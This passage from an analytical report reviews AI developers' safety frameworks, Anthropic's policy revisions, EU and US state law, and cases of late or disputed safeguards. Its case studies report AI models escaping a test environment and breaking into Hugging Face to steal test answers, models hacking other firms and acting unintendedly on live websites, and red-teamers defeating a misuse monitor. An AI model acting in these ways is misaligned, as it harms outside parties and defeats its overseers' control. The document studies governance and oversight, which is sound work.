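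A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The outside reviewers receive a nearly complete version within a week after the Board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers cannot block a decision, and may finish their review after Anthropic has made it.

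Anthropic has also sought reviews that its policy did not require. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic had rated the risk very low. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported this rating and found significant problems with the report's analytical rigour. The review shows why a company's own rating is a weak basis for a decision to proceed, though it does not show that the risk was high.

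Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they called their work for METR relatively lightweight and said that it relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Such a veto would not fit the policy's rules for a required review, which let reviewers publish their concerns about the report or the company if they protect confidential information.

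### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In Appendix A, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve highly capable models.

The first is when Anthropic is well ahead, meaning that it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

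In the second situation, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs overall.

A third commitment applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

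Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models. One rival is very careful, and the other publishes almost nothing about its safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies. The first requires Anthropic to be in the lead, and the second requires strong evidence that both rivals are careful, so a single secretive or reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

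OpenAI should be unable to use its competitor exception when it lacks evidence about a rival, but Anthropic's appendix leaves Anthropic free to continue in that situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Developers could make the second commitment more useful by letting a trusted outside body inspect their safeguards and tell other developers whether they are adequate.

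### Changes from version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the company can pause even when Appendix A does not require it, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic said this had already been true under version 3.0. The clarification states Anthropic's intent but does not restrict the company, since any company is free to pause.

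Version 3.2, from late April, gave the Trust the power to request a public or private external review of any Risk Report or part of one. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly. These changes are more substantial because a body outside management can now demand a review even if no model is highly capable.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It had covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce world-class experts, which is a harder test to meet. But Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm involved, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it.

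The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that, according to the August Risk Report, the company's models may significantly help relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to track the real threat more closely. That may be right, but the company changed the wording when its models were close to the old threshold, which makes the change harder to trust.

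The latest version appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, from 8 July 2026. It lets the company split an external review among several reviewers and requires it to disclose every redaction in the public report. Anthropic must also share the complete report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with its other regular-clearance staff.

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic multiplies gains to measure progress, so if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' gains in one year, for a total gain of 81-fold (9 × 9).

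Since version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the company's best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the earlier ninefold pace. AI has then doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains. That could have been enough under version 3.1, but it isn't under version 3.4 because progress is no faster than before.

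Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress may continue. This makes sense as a forecast, but the same definition determines when external review becomes mandatory and when both commitments to delay apply. Narrowing it therefore makes these protections apply less often.

### Whether a Risk Report has relied on marginal risk

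Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, for February 2026, assessed both absolute and marginal risk, but justified continuing on the grounds that the absolute risks were low and the benefits outweighed them. It rated the risk from new biological and chemical weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

The benefits came mainly from Anthropic's position at the frontier, which the company argued helped it to develop safety techniques that others could copy, advise governments credibly and support valuable uses of AI, such as genomics research. It did not quantify these benefits. It also admitted that its work might speed up the whole industry. This possibility was hard to analyse and qualified the company's conclusion that risks were low.

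Anthropic will be able to use this argument for almost any future decision, because a long pause would always threaten its place at the frontier. The company wrote that it would not preserve that position no matter what, and that as risks rose it might have to rely more on the benefits to justify its decisions. It did not say what level of risk the benefits could no longer justify.

The August report probably did not depend on marginal risk either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that two of the four ratings rose but neither went above "low". The four extra analyses apply only when the absolute risk across the industry is high. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the company's decision to state both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic can state both without using marginal risk to justify proceeding.

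One of the higher ratings was for misalignment. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including cyberattacks by three of them during internal tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defended the new rating with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The Trust had not requested an external review, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time.

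### The dispute over the dropped pause rule

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine in February that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors advanced rapidly. Karnofsky had already argued for escape clauses, and the new policy goes further by limiting most of Anthropic's promises to what the company thinks it can achieve by itself. The policy also gives Anthropic less reason than before to deny that a model has crossed a threshold.

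Williams and Freund, who are more cautious about how strong the old commitment was, point out that regulation in California, New York and the European Union has built on such frameworks. Dropping a pause rule could therefore matter beyond Anthropic.

Mowshowitz and several commenters on LessWrong call the change a broken commitment. Anthropic can reply that its policy always allowed amendments and that it followed the procedure for making one. That is a good defence against the charge of breaking its own rules, but a weaker one against the charge of breaking a promise, because people relied on the pause expecting it to hold when stopping became expensive. If Anthropic can remove the pause before that happens, people have less reason to rely on the delays promised in Appendix A.

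The argument resumed in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model.

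These steps are good evidence that the company will sometimes sacrifice revenue for safety, but they do not show that it would stop without a rule requiring it to, since delaying one product costs much less than pausing for an unknown length of time.

The same month, Anthropic told prospective investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to implement adequate safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The 2023 policy would have required a pause in that situation, although companies list many unlikely dangers in disclosures to investors.

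In November, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement mainly criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pause commitments, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they may not all have wanted the old rule back.

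Amodei (2026) set out his position more fully that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He still wants the industry to slow down, and proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Such a law would directly address the collective action problem, at least among the companies it covered.

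Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a much weaker commitment than the original pause rule, which applied even if the company was confident it could finish the missing protections later.

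## What EU and US state law require when safeguards fall short

Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have turned parts of the voluntary system into law. In the EU, developers must keep the risk from their most capable models acceptable, although they largely define "acceptable" themselves. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so whether a company has broken the law can depend on how its exception clause is worded.

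### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can meet those duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and those that do not sign it must show that they comply in some other way. The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

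For each of these risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards required at each tier and explains why they would make the risk acceptable.

Under Measure 4.2, the central rule, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, it must make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then reassess the risks. The rule also covers models kept in-house, because "use" includes use by the company's own staff.

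The determination must include a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or attackers defeat the safeguards. If a company would accept one successful attack on its filters in every 100 attempts and its tests find one in 110, that result is probably too close to the limit. The margin must be wider for interim measures that staff have tested less.

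### Whether the Code allows a temporary departure

Nothing in the chapter lets a signatory accept an unacceptable risk for a limited time, in an emergency, or because a competitor is reckless. It does allow flexibility about how a company reaches acceptable risk:

- A company can choose its own safeguards against misuse if they are appropriate and hold up against attack. One of the listed examples is limiting access to vetted users.
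- It can replace most of the listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and must justify each replacement to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.
- It can introduce security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.
- It can skip the security commitment altogether for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

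The last of these is a narrow form of the marginal-risk argument. It is reasonable for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than the free one, and it does not excuse a company from its other safeguards.

In the terms used earlier, the Code permits substitution but not tolerance. A company that wants to run weaker filters for eight weeks can still argue that the risk during those weeks is acceptable. Unlike the American nuclear guidelines, the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. It also sets no deadline for withdrawing a model already on sale, requiring this only "as necessary".

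### What the AI Office must be told

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safeguards and their limitations, and explain how the company decided to proceed. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report.

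The company gives the AI Office the report, normally unredacted, by the time it puts the model on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. This extension, the clearest grace period in the chapter, applies to the report and not to the safeguards.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least once a year, recording each time they failed to follow them and why. If they risk failing again, they need a plan to fix the problem. This assessment comes close to the record that section 6.2 of Anthropic's old policy lacked, but the chapter does not require companies to send it to the AI Office or publish it. The AI Office can follow amendments more easily, because signatories must send it the new framework within five business days of its approval, with a log of what changed and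 why.

The reporting rules are weaker for training. The company must judge the risk acceptable to keep training, but it only has to submit its first Model Report when it puts the model on the market. The AI Office may therefore not learn of a questionable decision to keep training until months after it was made.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also order a company to take a model off the market, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). These powers enforce the AI Act, so a signatory that ignores the Code would be fined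 for breaching its duties under the Act rather than the Code.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to such incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Commission's questions to the two companies in late November.

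No fine appears to have followed by early December. In October, the procedural rules for fines were still a draft, described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise these models.

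One early episode suggests that the system depends heavily on companies reporting their own incidents. After OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports. Under the Code, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

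### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, takes what an analysis for the California State Assembly called a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk, including its thresholds and safeguards. The law does not set a level of acceptable risk, nor does it specify what the thresholds must be, which safeguards they require, or whether the company must ever pause.

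A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need anyone's approval, and the law does not require the justification to be good. The law also does not specify which version binds the company until then. A company could amend its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday, and publish the change four weeks later. This would be risky, because the attorney general might argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published.

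California prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a failure to comply with the company's own framework. That is small compared with the EU's maximum fine, which would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises might harm it more than California's penalty.

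The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. These employees are among the few people likely to know that a required filter is missing.

### The legal effect of a written exception

The California law requires a company to follow its own framework. A company that properly uses an exception in that framework is still complying with it, and so avoids a penalty it could have faced under a stricter framework.

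Suppose three companies release similar models with the same weak filters. The public faces the same danger from all three, but the company that promised the most has the greatest legal exposure. The first company promised in its framework not to deploy without filters that have passed a red-team test, so it broke its framework on the day of release. The second made the same promise but allowed interim measures that give equal assurance, if two executives approve them. It broke its framework only if it skipped the approval or the measures fall short. The third wrote that it "may consider a range of appropriate mitigations", so it is hard to identify any commitment it broke.

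The wording of the exception also determines what the attorney general has to prove. The good-faith exemption covers statements, not failures to follow a framework. If the framework says that a substitute must give the same assurance, a company could be in violation even if it sincerely but wrongly believed that its substitute did. If the framework requires only that executives judge the substitute adequate, their judgement may be enough to comply. A lawyer advising the company would probably prefer the second wording, even though the public learns much less from it.

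The conditions attached to an exception are enforceable too. OpenAI promises to say so publicly if it lowers safeguards in response to a reckless competitor, so lowering them secretly could breach both its framework and the law.

The law's incentive to write vaguely is a flaw. Requiring every exception to include certain details, such as an end date and a public notice, would address it better than banning exceptions. Under a ban, a company facing penalties for missing a deadline might delete the promise altogether. A detailed exception also gives the attorney general an approver to question and records to request. The ban on misleading statements already limits vagueness somewhat, because a company with a flexible framework still may not claim that a missing safeguard is running.

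SB 53 also restricts the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous answers. Anthropic took the same approach in 2023, before it added its competitor exception.

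### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the prohibition and replaced the original article with one close to California's law.

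The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its only bar on deployment is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. A company that met these requirements and followed its own framework could therefore legally release a dangerous model.

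New York is stricter than California in some respects. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and safeguards, so the attorney general could argue that a very vague framework does not comply. Penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, which might include notice of exceptions.

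### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 but, unlike California and New York, it also requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

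Law firms disagree about when the rest takes effect. DLA Piper (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for everything except the audits, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 2028 for the duty to publish a framework. A cautious company would prepare for the earlier date.

Since companies must implement their frameworks, an auditor should be able to check whether executives approved an exception and met its conditions. That would be a significant improvement on a company checking itself. But the audit tests only compliance with the framework, so a company with a permissive exception could pass every year. Payment-card assessors have a stronger role because they must also judge the substitute safeguard.

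### Eight weeks on interim measures

Suppose a large developer releases a model in the EU and all three states on Monday 1 March 2027. Its framework requires new misuse filters, which will not be ready until 26 April. Until then, the company uses last year's filters and extra monitoring, under an exception in its framework that allows interim measures.

| Regime | Written or published | Reported to the government | If the framework had no exception |
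|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable with the old filters; public summary if needed | Model Report by 1 March, or by 22 March with an interim report first | Company records the failure and its reasons in its next framework assessment |
| California | Transparency report by 1 March, summarising risk assessments and steps taken under the framework | Summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, usually every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
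| New York | The same report, based on a more detailed framework | The same summaries, and a disclosure statement before release | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | A similar transparency report | A disclosure statement before release | Attorney general can sue; an auditor could find the failure from 2028 |

Only the EU regime requires the company to show that deploying the model with the old filters for eight weeks is an acceptable risk. If it cannot, the exception in its own framework does not excuse it, and it has to wait or restrict access. In the three states, the exception is sufficient as long as the company met its conditions.

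None of the state laws expressly requires the company to announce that a safeguard is missing. But the transparency report must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework, and an honest summary would probably mention the interim measures. The company could describe them only as "safeguards", but that might be misleading if readers would take it to mean the new filters.

Now suppose that in the third week a user gets detailed weapon instructions past the old filters, but the company closes the account before anyone is hurt. Under the EU Code, this could count as a near miss that undermines the company's justification, and the company would then have to update its Model Report. California and New York would generally not require an incident report, because their definitions of an incident mostly depend on actual harm.

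If the filters are still not ready on 26 April, none of the four regimes automatically ends the deployment. In the EU, the company would have to update its report to the AI Office if it had listed a missed deadline as a condition that would undermine its justification. In the states, staying on the old filters would breach the company's framework if it had written an expiry date into its exception. Otherwise, it could keep using them.

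## Cases in which safeguards were late, replaced or disputed

No leading developer appears to have announced that it was running a model under a written exception. When a model reached a capability threshold, or testers could no longer rule out that it had, companies dealt with missing or doubtful safeguards in other ways. The table lists the main cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Model | Safeguard in question | What the developer did |
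|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protections against help with cyberattacks | Planned more tests and faster work on the protections |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 security and deployment standards | Narrowed the security standard, then applied both |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Protections against misaligned behaviour in internal use | Said the requirement had an extra condition |
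| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A written case that sabotage risks are acceptable | Published a sabotage report while finding that the threshold had not been crossed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Containment during testing | Paused some research and tightened controls |
| August–September 2026 | Astra | Safeguards for Critical cyber capability | Delayed training and release, then restricted access |
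| October 2026 | Claude models | Controls on tests with live internet access | Suspended the access |

### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never before applied to a deployed model. It had been preparing the safeguards since its previous release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had improved on tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to start refining them early. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several of the tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

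Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having determined that the model crossed the threshold, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model. It presented the decision as erring on the side of caution, though its policy already required ASL-3 in cases of doubt. The company still deserves some credit for following that rule, because a more optimistic reading of the tests would have saved it a lot of work.

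The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerns chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added slower monitoring of completed exchanges, rewards for people who reported ways past the classifiers, and a process for fixing those weaknesses within days or weeks. Testers found a small number of potentially effective attacks before launch, and Anthropic said it had found effective remedies.

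Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who needed access to the model weights had to get a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy the weights unnoticed, because the files are so large. About 5.2 percent of employees worked on security, within the 5 to 10 percent the company had expected to need.

Anthropic described the data limits as preliminary, and its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some people or systems were therefore still exempt from some controls when Anthropic declared the standard met. Such exemptions are common in corporate security, but the report did not give their number, reasons or end dates.

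### The amendment eight days earlier

On 14 May, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic explained in the change log that its main concern about weapons was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. Because relatively few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought insiders did not change the risk much. For automated research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not generally depend on theft.

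The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but a single employee who stole and published the weights would still give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared.

Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first applied, which suggested that the company's security might not have met the earlier wording, though outsiders could not check. One critic added that the narrower standard was far too weak for models that could automate AI research, but conceded that other companies had promised less.

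The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The two-person rule gave some protection against insiders even though the standard no longer required it. Anthropic did not state in its report whether its security would have met the previous version of the standard. Doing so would have settled much of the dispute.

If the security did fall short, Anthropic could have used interim measures under section 6.2 instead of amending the policy. That would have left the standard intact, but the public might never have heard about it. The amendment was more open, though it lowered the standard for every later model.

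*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post from the same month, raises a separate objection about ASL-4. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In March 2025 it recorded that it was dropping this commitment because dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the commitment, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3.

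Anthropic had relaxed a rule once before after failing to meet it. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, sensibly arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The public knows of the delay only because Anthropic reported it.

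### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind reported in its spring 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company planned to respond by testing more often and speeding up work on the relevant protections. It did not withdraw the model, which had been publicly available since March.

The early warning worked roughly as it should, since the required protections were not yet due. But outsiders could not tell how close the model was to the critical level or when the protections would be ready.

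### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High capability for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber benchmarks. OpenAI was not certain the model had High capability but could not rule it out.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and tracked risky accounts. It also asked people who often used the riskiest cyber functions to verify their identity through a trusted-access programme. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework names such a programme as a possible safeguard.

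Testers found serious gaps in the monitor. In 1,375 hours, red-teamers found six techniques that defeated it on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop an attack that got prohibited answers to about 78 percent of test requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided that the red team's findings should not block the release, because the monitor was only one layer of protection and the company would fix the gaps. Because its test of risk was general, OpenAI could call the safeguards sufficient while knowing that one of them had gaps.

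The public dispute was about a different requirement in OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The group argued that this violated SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

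OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the original wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

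OpenAI's interpretation is a reasonable account of the danger, since a model that cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to copy itself out of the company or sabotage months of research. But OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not tell whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked that capability.

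Some evidence in the system card supported the opposite view. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found little covert behaviour but greater skill at sabotage than in earlier models. It warned that this might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

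The interpretation mattered because, if the requirement applied, OpenAI had not met it. The company had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the first serious dispute about a framework under SB 53 has not led to a ruling on who may interpret an unclear promise.

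### Sabotage reports near the research threshold

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty that month. Its 2025 policy required ASL-3 security and a written "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

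On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. For this reason, when it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It now published the report for Opus 4.6.

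Anthropic responded to doubt better than OpenAI did. It did much of the work that the threshold would have required before settling whether the model had crossed it. But because Anthropic still formally found that the model had not crossed the threshold, its report did not have to meet the standard for an affirmative case. The policy also left unclear how much doubt was too much, and the executives who approved releases also decided whether a difficult, subjective assessment was good enough. This soon mattered less in practice, because Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

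### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's February interpretation caused problems for the company in July, when two of its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted several specialists who thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development.

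Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, but that it could be disputed. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. In August, it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

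Johnston had a stronger argument about the safeguards at the High level. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Safeguards against misalignment now looked necessary even under OpenAI's own interpretation.

OpenAI later said that before the break-in it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its largest training runs, and had not covered every training run or test in which a model used tools. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The company apparently had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to this research.

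Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then checked each workload before letting it resume.

### The delay to Astra

Astra is the clearest case of a developer delaying and restricting a model because its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

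On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable OpenAI had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

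OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity.

Only 27 days passed between the announcement and the release. OpenAI had not published a planned release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was a real delay. The Hugging Face break-in also helped prompt the slowdown, whereas a framework working as intended would have slowed the research before a model attacked another company.

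OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the same pressures. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outpacing safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two positions are compatible because the companies had different models and protections, but each company was judging its own models and protections.

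OpenAI also had reasons to publicise its restraint. Later in August, it asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said such rules could protect established developers from smaller rivals while also being necessary. The rules would require measures OpenAI was already paying for, which makes its request more credible as a safety measure but also more convenient for the company.

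### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. This simple fallback stops further harm from such tests while staff work on better controls, and it is much easier than withdrawing a product because customers lose nothing. However, staff may learn less about how a model behaves on the real internet by testing it on a simulated one.

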